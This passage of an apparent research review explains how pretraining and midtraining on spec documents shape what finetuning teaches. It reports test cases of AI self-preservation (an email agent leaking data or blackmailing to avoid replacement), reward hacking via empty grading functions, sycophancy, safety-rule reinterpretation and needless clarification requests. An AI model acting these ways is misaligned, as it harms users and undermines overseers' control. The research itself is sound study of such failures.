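### How pretraining biases later finetuning

The two readings can both be true. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically how a very simple network combines old and new features in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. The network's output is a weighted sum of the input features, and each feature's weight comes from multiplying weights in two layers. After pretraining, they reset the second layer so that the output is zero again, but the first layer still reflects what the network learned. They assume that finetuning continues until the network fits its training data perfectly.

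When there are more features than examples, many different sets of weights fit the data. The main theorem says which set the network ends up with: the one with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty on a feature can depend on how strongly pretraining used it. In one limiting case, the penalty is

Σ bᵢ² / |aᵢ|

where aᵢ is the weight of feature *i* after pretraining and bᵢ is its weight after finetuning. Features that were important in pretraining are cheap to use again.

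When subject and location always agree in the finetuning data, as in the hawk and director sentences, any two weights that add up to 1 fit equally well. If pretraining gave subject a weight of 4 and location a weight of 1, the penalty is lowest with 0.8 on subject and 0.2 on location. The finetuned network then labels the hiker in the meadow by subject. If the pretraining weights were swapped, it would label by location, even with the same finetuning data.

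In other limiting cases, pretraining has no influence on the penalty, and the network either tends to use few features or spreads the weight over many. A network provably cannot maximize both its reliance on pretrained features and its tendency to use few features. An intermediate network has some of each, which helps when the new task needs only a few of the pretrained features. Starting pretraining with relatively small weights in the early layers makes this intermediate behavior more likely.

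How far finetuning reuses old features therefore depends on the starting weights as well as on the data. However, the researchers tested the theory on image classifiers and on small transformers that did modular arithmetic, not on large language models like davinci, and their formulas for the error use a method from physics that is not fully rigorous. The theory also describes finetuning on one fixed task, so it explains which feature a network will prefer when the data fit more than one equally well, but not how a model learns to use the evidence in a prompt.

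### Which knowledge finetuning can build on

A model may have knowledge that it cannot use when learning something new. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this with facts such as which continent a place is on. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They then finetuned models on the animals for some places, without mentioning continents, and tested them on other places. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can infer the animal for Munich only by using its existing knowledge of the two cities.

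Before finetuning, the researchers checked how well a simple linear classifier could read the continent from the model's internal activity at the name of the place. They did the same for 70 kinds of fact in 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Within each model, the facts that the classifier could read more accurately generalized better after finetuning, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. The correlations were still between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers adjusted for how well the model could state the facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of subjects and answers.

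The ability to state a fact predicted generalization less well. The correlation was between 0.63 and 0.74, and fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after adjusting for how readable the facts were. The errors also suggest a link to the internal activity. When a finetuned model chose the wrong animal, that animal stood for one of the classifier's top three answers 21.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the subjects.

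The study did not experimentally change how readable a fact was, so something else could cause both readability and generalization. Still, it suggests that "already there" is a matter of degree. Finetuning may easily bring out knowledge stored in a convenient form, while knowledge the model can only recite may need much more training.

### What the ambiguous prompts brought out or added

Finetuning on unambiguous control prompts failed, which shows that davinci needed more than practice with the format. This rules out the view that almost any finetuning would bring out the ability, as almost any did for instruction following in the experiments by Hewitt and colleagues. Davinci may still have had the ability, because some training data fail to bring out an ability that is there. Finetuning on chess games did not bring out instruction following, and the control prompts did not require davinci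 to compare two rules. If the ability was missing, those prompts could not have added it either, so the result is consistent with finetuning adding the ability or bringing it out.

The small amount of data supports the view that finetuning brings out an existing ability. The labels in one prompt depend only on which of two features counts and which letter goes with which value, so they contain about two bits of information for an ideal learner. A learner that gave both letters equal probability would need one bit per label, or about 12 per prompt. Even if davinci had gone from such guessing to ideal performance, it would have taken about 10 bits from the labels of each prompt, or 2,700 bits in all. That is about 340 bytes, less than the short maths program for Olmo3. It is enough to select one of many existing ways of answering, but seems very little for building a general method of inference.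 It could perhaps teach a simple trick, such as remembering the letter for each combination of values.

Davinci also made some use of disambiguating examples before any finetuning. In tests by Si and colleagues, eight such examples roughly doubled the odds that it would use the intended feature. Finetuning may have strengthened this weak response. The evidence that finetuning added an ability is stronger for the flight recommendations, where researchers could read beliefs about the user from Gemma's internal activity after Bayesian teaching but not before. But the original model may already have been able to form such beliefs, and done so only when a prompt led it to.

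We could learn more by testing the model before finetuning. Qu recommends sampling many complete solutions and testing each component skill separately. Repeated sampling is useless when there are only two possible answers, because ten random guesses include the right letter 99.9% of the time. A better test would compare the probabilities the model assigns to X and Y in two prompts that differ in a single label.

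Both prompts would begin with the hawk (X) and the director (Y). The hiker would then be labelled X in the first prompt, which supports the location rule, and Y in the second, which supports the subject rule. The model would then label "The duck is in the theatre". The correct answer is Y in the first prompt and X in the second, the opposite of the hiker's label. A model that copied letters from the prompt would therefore shift the wrong way, and remembering combinations of subject and location would not help, because no earlier sentence has an animal indoors. The experimenter would also need to vary the order of the sentences, in case the model just reverses the last label.

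If the model's probabilities consistently shifted in the right direction before finetuning, the ability to compare the rules was already there, at least in a weak form, and finetuning strengthened it or stopped other preferences from hiding it. If they did not shift, even with varied wording and more examples, that would be stronger evidence that finetuning added the ability, especially if the model could already sort sentences by each feature separately. This evidence would not be conclusive, since some other prompt might have worked. Finetuning on only 5, 20 or 80 of the prompts would then help distinguish the two explanations, because an ability that was already there should appear after very few. Researchers could run these tests on an open base model before repeating the original finetuning on it.

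## How earlier training decides what ambiguous examples teach

Tamkin and colleagues used a small ambiguous dataset to change how a model responds to later prompts. Researchers can also keep such a dataset fixed and change the training that comes before it. The theory of Anguita and colleagues suggests this could change what the model learns from the dataset, because pretraining can determine which of two tied features their simple network relies on.

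Even the choice of ordinary pretraining text may matter. In a small preliminary experiment, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) continued pretraining a partly trained version of OLMo3-32B, an open model, on different selections of text. On one test, the model kept switching between matching surface patterns and generalising when the text was selected randomly. Training on text selected to encourage one of these behaviours made that behaviour stable.

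### The same cheese preferences for two different reasons

Some AI developers write a document, called a model spec or constitution, that describes how their assistant should behave, and then usually finetune the model on conversations in which the assistant behaves that way. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, argue that these conversations are often ambiguous about the intended lesson, because the same behaviour can follow from different principles. They add a stage between pretraining and finetuning, in which the model trains on varied synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

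Li and colleagues demonstrated the method with chats in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. An assistant might have these preferences because it likes affordable things, likes American things, or just likes those cheeses. They wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American culture. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then finetuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

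The two models then differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. The affordability model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The American-culture model agreed more with pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The results are averages over four training runs. Since the chats were identical, the difference must come from the documents.

The chats mattered too, even though they fit both values. Models that trained on the documents and then on general instructions, without the cheese chats, showed the values less strongly. Bayes' rule offers one explanation. The numbers in this table are invented:

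| Explanation | Prior, no documents | After the chats | Prior, affordability documents | After the chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes affordable things | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Likes American things | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Likes only these cheeses | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Has no such preferences | 0.95 | 0 | 0.66 | 0 |

The chats rule out the last explanation and fit the other three equally well. With the documents, affordability is 30 times as probable as American culture both before and after the chats. But the chats raise the probability of affordability from 0.30 to 0.88, because the documents had already made it the most probable of the three remaining explanations, so it gets most of the probability that the last one had.

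On this account, the documents change which rule the model prefers in a tie, without making it better at using evidence that breaks the tie. A strong preference can even outweigh that evidence. Suppose the assistant in a later chat chooses an expensive American cheese over a cheap French one. A learner that assumes a 5% error rate would count this as 19 to 1 evidence in favour of American culture, but its earlier preference would still leave it favouring affordability by about 1.6 to 1. In the simulations by Anguita and colleagues, relying on pretrained features worked best when the new task used the same features, but a network that relied little on pretraining did best when the task used entirely different ones.

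Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found that descriptions can also speed up later learning from examples. They first finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on questions and answers about three invented chatbots, with no examples of how the chatbots talk. One of them, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels. They then finetuned this model and an unmodified GPT-4o on Axolotl-style answers, in seven rounds of 50. In the first round, only 30 to 40% of the words in the answers began with a vowel, so the examples only hinted at the habit. By the last round, more than 90% did.

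After four rounds, the model that had learned the descriptions used as many vowel words as the other model did after seven. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, did not benefit from the descriptions. The experiment tested only one habit, and the comparison model was not finetuned on anything else in place of the descriptions. Some of the difference could therefore come from side effects of training on the descriptions, which also made the model's answers shorter.

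### An agent that learns it will be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested their method on a safety problem in which a model working as a company's email agent learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It could try to prevent this by leaking company information or endangering an employee. The finetuning data instead consisted of single exchanges in which the assistant follows its spec. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a good end may not justify harmful means, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

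The table shows how often the models took misaligned actions, in percent. The baseline with reasoning finetunes the model on conversations that include the assistant's written reasoning.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of these stages | 68 | 54 |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then conversations | 5 | 7 |

The documents made a very large difference for Qwen2.5. Qwen3 had less left to gain because it had already improved a lot with the conversations alone. Both models also did better than the baseline when trained on the documents and then on conversations without written reasoning. Li and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, because developers want to monitor a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, and training directly on that reasoning could make it less informative.

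This test provides weaker evidence about ambiguity than the cheese experiment because it had no second spec that fitted the same conversations but implied different behaviour. The documents also dealt directly with self-preservation, so they may have taught the models about the test situation as well as how to interpret the conversations. The Qwen models were already assistants, whereas the Llama models in the cheese experiment were base models.

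Earlier training may matter so much because a model falls back on it in situations that later training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 consisted mostly of ordinary chats and didn't show the model how to behave as an agent with tools. The researchers think the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. In one of their scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training a base model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the stories did not target the test scenarios.

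### How many demonstrations the documents replace

Li and colleagues varied the number of finetuning conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Adding the documents helped at every size. With them, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach similar results. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning and 10 times fewer with it. These figures come from one training run at each size.

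The method still needs many documents, however. If a conversation averages 1,000 tokens, the smallest set of demonstrations contains about 1.3 million tokens, or 3% as much text as the documents. The sixtyfold reduction in demonstrations spans almost the entire range tested, so about 1,300 conversations with the documents must have worked roughly as well as 80,000 without them. On the same assumption, the total training text falls only by about half, from 80 million tokens to 42 million. The method makes most sense when good demonstrations are scarce and documents are cheap to generate.

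When trained on enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about equally well with and without the documents. Misaligned actions were close to zero in both cases, so a harder test might still show a difference. More conversations about varied dilemmas, unlike more of the same chats about cheese, could also make the documents matter less by ruling out some of the generalizations that had fit the data equally well.

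### Rules and the reasons behind them

A rule in a spec can also be ambiguous, because it may fit several purposes that call for different actions only in a case its writer didn't foresee. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values behind each rule, and the third added many detailed subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and the amount of training data was the same for all three.

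Adding subrules and explaining the values each reduced misaligned actions. Each also made the model less likely to reinterpret its own safety rules to justify something harmful. With the bare rules, this happened in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3. Subrules lowered the rates to 12% and 2%, and explanations lowered them to 2% and 0%. Explanations worked better than subrules, although the difference on Qwen3 is small.

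Kutasov and colleagues also found that demonstrations worked better when they included reasons. They finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resists temptations similar to those in the tests. This lowered the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the assistant's values and ethics, which gave the model more information about why the assistant resisted.

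A very different dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked about as well as 85 million tokens of conversations that resembled the tests. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions rose to 19%. Rewriting can improve an answer in many ways, so the better results may not be due to the reasons alone.

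Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In their tests, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of a different kind of document tended to disappear after training on reasoning.

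### Positive traits in Gemini 3 Flash

In 2026, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team adapted these methods to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of positive traits. For midtraining, the team generated blog posts, emails, research papers and Reddit threads about a Gemini that had the traits. For finetuning, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote chat responses under instructions that described the relevant trait. The team then trained Flash on these responses without the instructions.

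The chats were single exchanges about difficult advice, and the four tests were very different. In one, a simulated therapy client tried to get the model to confirm a delusion. Another put the model under pressure to break a constraint to perform well. The third was similar to the email-agent test, and in the fourth an auditing model tried for five turns to get the model to violate the traits. Chat finetuning improved the results on all four tests, by varying amounts. Midtraining improved most of the results and often added to the benefit of the chats.

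The chats seem to have contributed more here than in Li and colleagues' experiments. This may be because the responses in the chats already expressed the traits clearly, which left less ambiguity for the documents to resolve. The models and training data differ too much to be sure.

The team's first midtrained models could name more of the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. In the Claude experiments, though, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better. What a model can recall probably affects its behaviour only once the training on documents reaches a certain quality.

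The team spent weeks on midtraining without positive results, and the models often lost general abilities. They think it helped to start from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a finished assistant, and to use a traits document that explained how to weigh the traits against each other. They did not test most of these changes separately. Mixing ordinary chat data into the finetuning also helped preserve abilities such as tool use.

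One of the team's early datasets was unintentionally ambiguous. They wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they gave it examples of unclear requests followed by a question from the assistant. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the user asked "What is 1+1?", because the examples fitted both "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask". Adding clear requests with direct answers would have ruled out "always ask".

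### Learning which sources to trust

Earlier training can also change how much a model learns from a given text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this by marking texts with random strings. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on facts about 4,000 famous people. In most of the data, they replaced the person's name with a random alias such as "xyz".

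The model trained on two kinds of short text. Definitions began with one of two tags, each a random six-character string, and linked an alias to a person, as in "xyz Cleopatra". Question-answer pairs gave facts about the person behind an alias, for example that xyz was a queen. No training text contained both a definition and a question, so the model could connect them only through its weights.

In the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. For example, a definition with the unreliable tag might say that "abc" was Socrates, while the answers described someone who had lived in the UK. The second stage contained only definitions, for new aliases and new people, and all of them were true, whatever their tag. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases.

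| Share of people | Stage | Definition | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | First | Reliable tag, true | Yes |
| 25% | First | Unreliable tag, false | Yes |
| 10% | First | None | Yes, with aliases |
| 10% | First | None | Yes, with real names |
| 8% | Second | Reliable tag, true | No |
| 8% | Second | Unreliable tag, true | No |
| 8% | Second | New tag, true | No |
| 6% | Neither | None | No |

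After the second stage, the model answered more questions correctly about aliases whose definitions had carried the reliable tag than about the other aliases. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases, so the meaning of particular strings cannot explain it. The second stage contained no questions, and the model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so this stage gave it no reason to treat the tags differently. The first stage must have changed what the model learned from the definitions.

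Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. McCoy and Griffiths used a special procedure to make their network better at later learning, but here ordinary finetuning was enough. In terms of Bayes' rule, the tag works like an assumed error rate. The first stage therefore changed how the model used evidence, whereas the cheese documents changed which explanation it preferred.

The comparison groups show that the model was far from an ideal learner. In the first stage, true definitions helped it answer questions, but false ones made its answers slightly worse than having no definition did, so it did not ignore them completely. More puzzlingly, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cannot explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, the model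 did better with the reliable tag.

They also varied how often the tags were right. When the tags were unrelated to whether a definition was true, the model treated both tags alike. The more informative the tags became, the more it favored definitions with the reliable tag. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions about those same aliases contradicted the false definitions. Learned reliance on a source can thus outweigh direct evidence that the source is wrong in a particular case.

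The effect became noticeable in Pythia models with about a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. It also appeared in a tiny transformer trained from scratch on number puzzles and in an image classifier, so it does not depend on pretraining or language. It depended on word order, appearing reliably only when the person's name came last in the definition. All these experiments used artificial data, and it is still uncertain how strongly models learn to trust sources in ordinary training text.

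### Two explanations for the effect of the tags

The first explanation concerns the direction in which each training example moves the weights. Suppose the model takes a small training step on a definition *d*. The error on a related question *q* changes by approximately

ΔL_q ≈ −η ∇L_q · ∇L_d

where η is the step size and the gradients ∇L_q and ∇L_d show how each error depends on the weights. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also reduces the error on the question. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without getting better at answering.

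Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage aligns these gradients more closely for the reliable tag. They measured the alignment for second-stage definitions and questions before the model had trained on them, and it was higher with the reliable tag. The alignment may come from training in small batches, which tends to favour weights where the gradients of different examples agree. The effect weakened as the batches grew and almost disappeared when each batch held nearly all the data, which is consistent with this explanation. But larger batches also lowered accuracy in general, so this evidence is not conclusive.

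The second explanation is that the model stores definitions slightly differently depending on their tag, and learns to retrieve mainly the reliable ones because they help it answer questions. It would then store new definitions with the reliable tag in the same way as the earlier reliable ones, which it has already learned to retrieve.

To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict an alias's tag from the model's internal activity while it answered a question. The classifier succeeded when definitions began with the alias, but failed when they began with the tag, as in the main experiment. The effect appears with both word orders, so it probably does not require the model to identify the tag while answering. The model might still retrieve definitions only from where it stores reliable ones, which would give it nothing useful for the other aliases.

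The two explanations are compatible, since one describes how training produces the effect and the other how the weights might store it. Knowing that one tag means "true" and the other "false" doesn't explain the whole effect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by replacing the tags with "is" and "is not" and skipping the first stage. Questions asking for names showed that the model had learned more from the "is" definitions, but questions about facts, such as where a person had lived, did not.

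### Making a finetuning step work like a prompt

Lampinen and colleagues found that a model can often draw conclusions from facts in its prompt that it misses after finetuning on the same facts. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) tried to close this gap by first meta-training Llama 3.2 1B so that a single later training step on a text would have the same effect as putting the text in the prompt.

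For a text *c* and a question *q* about it, the procedure takes a training step on the text, which turns the starting weights θ into θ′. It then adjusts θ to make the following difference small, averaged over many texts and questions:

D( P_original(answer | c, q) ‖ P_θ′(answer | q) )

P_original is the original model's answer probabilities with the text in its prompt, and P_θ′ is the updated model's answer probabilities without it. D measures how far apart the two are. Another term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. This method is like McCoy and Griffiths's, except that the model learns from its own prompted answers and needs no correct ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried training on correct answers and got very similar results.

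The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the version that used correct answers in training.

| Test | One step, before meta-training | One step, after | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 47.3 | 58.6 | 87.7 |
| Continuing a Wikipedia text | 29.1 | 37.2 | 43.0 |

Meta-training closed 28% of the gap on the first test and 58% on the second. When Zhang and colleagues limited the finetuning step to a small, simple change in the weights, accuracy on the first test rose to 72.0%, closing about 60% of the gap. They suspect the limit helped because they had too little data to meta-train a less restricted step.

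The improvement hardly carried over to other kinds of text. Meta-training on Wikipedia raised accuracy on questions about passages from 47.3% to only 47.8%. The model also had trouble learning several texts at once. After learning 16 passages together, the model meta-trained on single passages scored 39.6%, compared with 42.6% for the model without meta-training. Meta-training on groups of 16 raised the score to 46.6%. A dataset of a few hundred examples would be a much harder test.

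Even if the method worked perfectly, it would not resolve ambiguity in the finetuning data. The model would learn whatever it would have concluded from the same examples in a prompt, including its preferences between rules that fit them equally well. For example, finetuning Llama 3.1 8B on the ambiguous number lists would teach it to take the first number.

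## How far the change spreads and whether it lasts

Most of the experiments so far tested a model immediately after finetuning, on prompts similar to the training prompts. In use, the model will also be given unfamiliar tasks and different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), and someone may well train it further. Each of these conditions needs its own test, because a change that carries over to new tasks may still disappear after further training or appear under only one system prompt.

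### New tasks

The finetuned davinci improved on features held out of its training, but the test sentences were almost identical to the training sentences. Instruction tuning provides broader evidence, because it also trains a model to work out a task from its prompt. In *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) trained T5-Large, an early Google model, on 619 language tasks and tested it on 93 tasks from other categories. Ten training items per task were enough for good in-context learning on the new tasks. Performance got worse as the researchers raised the limit towards 5,000 items per task, even though the dataset grew from 6,190 items to about 1.5 million.

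Long practice on the same tasks seems to damage general knowledge from pretraining. After instruction tuning, the model was also worse at learning new tasks through finetuning. Adding one step on ordinary pretraining text for every three steps of instruction tuning reduced this damage and improved in-context learning, even though the added text taught no new tasks. This suggests that adding new kinds of ambiguous prompts would help transfer more than adding thousands of prompts about the same four features.

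The choice of examples in each training prompt also matters. *Contrast Matters* (2026) finetuned four open models on prompts with labelled examples, for tasks such as translation and writing database queries. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little from closely related examples at test time. Models trained with very similar examples did worse when the prompt had no close match, and copied labels from the prompt more often. Training on a mixture of similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems. In AmbiBench, most sentences have a close match earlier in the prompt, so a model gets little practice working without one.

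### New system prompts

Developers often finetune a model under one fixed system prompt. The new behaviour sometimes appears only under that prompt and sometimes appears everywhere. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the difference using the model's default persona, the character it shows when no system prompt or role is given. A system prompt such as "You are a secretary" produces a local persona, but in their account the default persona still influences the model's answers. Finetuning should therefore affect every context if it changes the default persona, but only the local context if it changes just a local persona.

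In a preliminary experiment, Qwen3-4B was finetuned to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, and it then accepted all of them. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26%, compared with 0% for the original model.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, finetuned on four behaviours: mentioning goblins (inspired by an unwanted habit of an OpenAI model), reasoning briefly, sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem) and reward hacking (here, writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem). There were 15 system prompts for each behaviour, and a separate model was trained for each combination of starting model, behaviour and prompt, making 120 in total.

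In all 1,000 sycophancy training examples, the user's answer was correct and the assistant praised it, so the data were ambiguous between "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user proposes". Many of the finetuned models also confirmed wrong answers.

Zhao and colleagues measure how closely a behaviour stays with its training prompt by its narrowness:

Δ(s_train) = B(s_train) − (1/|S|) Σ B(s), summed over s in S

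B(s) is how strongly the finetuned model shows the behaviour under system prompt s, usually measured as the percentage of answers that contain it. S is the set of system prompts other than the training prompt, excluding any that ask for the behaviour. If a model mentions goblins in 60% of its answers under the training prompt and in 10%, 20% and 30% under three others (an average of 20%), the narrowness is 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points. If the model learned the behaviour, a low value means that it spread widely.

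Zhao and colleagues measured how far each system prompt moves a model from its default persona. Before any finetuning, they combined the prompt with 10,000 web texts, averaged the model's internal activity at the end of the input, and compared this average with the one for no system prompt. Greater distance went with narrower behaviour after finetuning, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The abstract describes a correlation with similarity, but the results show that narrowness rises with distance.) In a simple linear fit, distance would explain about half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama. The researchers therefore use distance only to compare training prompts, not to predict how far a particular behaviour will spread.

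To find which parts of the prompt support each behaviour, they also replaced the finetuned model's activations at chosen positions with the original model's and checked whether the behaviour weakened. The replacement had more effect at the system prompt for narrow behaviours, and at the short marker that opens the assistant's turn for broad ones. In a model that learned reward hacking as "a helpful assistant", replacing the activations at this marker in one layer lowered hacking from 72% to 46%. This fits the theory, since the marker is the same in every conversation, so a behaviour that depends on it can appear in all of them.

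### Earlier finetuning can make later habits spread

A model's training history also affects how far a new behaviour spreads. Zhao and colleagues finetuned Qwen on one behaviour without a system prompt, then on a second behaviour under a role such as the playful mentor. In every pairing, the second behaviour spread further than it did without the first stage. For example, first teaching Qwen to mention goblins lowered the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

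The effect was largest when both stages taught the same behaviour, partly because the first stage had already spread that behaviour. After the first stage, the model mentioned goblins in 46% of its answers under other system prompts. But training under a role then raised this to 68%. Without the first stage, the same training led the model to mention goblins in only 0.4% of its answers under other prompts.

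In a more direct test, the researchers used ordinary web text to train the playful mentor persona to answer exactly as the model would with no system prompt. This removed almost all of the distance between the two personas. Reward hacking that the model later learned as the playful mentor spread completely to the other prompts, and its narrowness fell from 18.5 to −0.1 points. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

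Distance from the default persona may not fully explain how far a behaviour spreads. When the researchers aligned two unrelated roles with each other, the mentor's distance from the default hardly changed, but the narrowness of sycophancy still fell to 16.9. Extra finetuning of any kind may make some behaviours spread more easily.

### Keeping a new behaviour in its context

Zhao and colleagues used their theory to design persona-preserving regularization, which adds a penalty when finetuning changes the default persona:

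L(θ) = L_task(θ; s_train) + w · E_x[ D( f₀(· | s_default, x) ‖ f_θ(· | s_default, x) ) ]

The first term is the usual error on the new task, under the training prompt. In the second, f₀ gives the original model's answer probabilities and f_θ gives the finetuned model's, both without a system prompt. D measures how far apart they are, averaged over inputs x, and w sets the strength of the penalty. When the researchers trained Qwen to mention goblins under a system prompt calling it "a helpful assistant", the penalty reduced the rate of goblin mentions under other system prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, even though it did not cover those prompts. Goblin mentions became slightly more common under the training prompt.

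They then tried a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning. Qwen solved coding problems but could also write its own grading function, and an empty function earned as much reward as a correct solution. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model exploited this in 42–55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt, and in 54% under a prompt that forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under all four prompts, including the training prompt, probably because the model rarely tried the exploit and so training had few chances to reward it.

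Accuracy was 43–45% with and without the penalty, compared with 37–43% before training. A standard penalty on changes under the training prompt also eliminated hacking, but accuracy was only 39–42%. The large fall in hacking is convincing, but the advantage over the standard penalty is less certain because it rests on a few points of accuracy in a small model.

Developers can also prepare a separate context in advance. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used midtraining to prepare models for an invented "quarantine" mode, then rewarded them for unsafe behaviour under system prompts that invoked it. Outside this mode, the models showed about as little unsafe behaviour as models trained with inoculation prompting, where the training prompt openly asks for the bad behaviour. But inoculation prompting still left hacking rates of 23–45% in the coding experiment by Zhao and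 colleagues.

A developer who trains a model on ambiguous prompts would usually want the new skill to appear everywhere. If the theory is right, training without a system prompt and without this penalty should help. But the four behaviours that Zhao and colleagues studied are all preferences for one kind of answer, so their results don't show whether using evidence better would spread across system prompts in the same way.

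### OpenAI's test after reasoning training

Whether a change survives further training may depend on what that training contains. Studies disagree most clearly about the effect of documents on how AIs behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with about 1% of the text made up of synthetic documents in which an AI faces temptations such as deceiving people or seeking power. The models then had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Those trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for models trained without the synthetic documents. After the same post-training, and with a request for good behaviour in the system prompt, the rates were 9% and 34%.

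OpenAI used documents from this collection to further train a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its older reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens) and a second on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs. A third copy got neither set. All three then went through reasoning post-training, which included finetuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions but no safety training.

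On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. The differences shrank further on questions from a safety textbook that the documents had not covered, and largely vanished in more realistic tests. The two document-trained models scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. On the remaining two, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs did better in a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

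On the chat tests, models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests the documents may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, however the AIs in them behaved.

These results are easier to reconcile with the positive ones once the data and later training are side by side:

| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Where an effect remained |
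|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs making good or bad choices, 5.5 billion tokens across pretraining and midtraining | Chats and preferred answers, with safety examples and multiple-choice practice | Multiple-choice questions |
| OpenAI | Part of the same collection, 340 million tokens in midtraining | Reasoning, with no safety training | Mainly multiple-choice questions |
| Li and colleagues | Explanations of a model spec, 41 million tokens | Conversations that follow the spec | Email-agent tests |
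| Kutasov and colleagues | A constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs | Reinforcement learning | Agent tests |

OpenAI found effects in the same direction as Tice and colleagues did on the one kind of test they shared. The later start probably isn't the main difference, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from midtraining alone. The multiple-choice practice in their post-training may have helped preserve the effect on multiple-choice questions. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the later conversations showed the behaviour that the documents had explained, so the two stages could reinforce each other. OpenAI's maths and coding problems gave the model no such practice. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about the assistant's intended character, which may carry over to agent tasks better than fictional scenarios about other AIs.

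Training a network on maths can change its expectations about AI behaviour, because every update changes weights that other behaviours also use. Under Bayes' rule, those expectations would stay the same, since maths problems are no evidence about AI behaviour. But the differences on multiple-choice questions survived OpenAI's reinforcement learning, so poor transfer to realistic situations may explain the result just as well as forgetting does. Many studies do not test whether their effects survive further training. Anthropic, for example, states that it did not test whether the alignment gains found by its automated researchers persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

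### When a few examples contradict the earlier training

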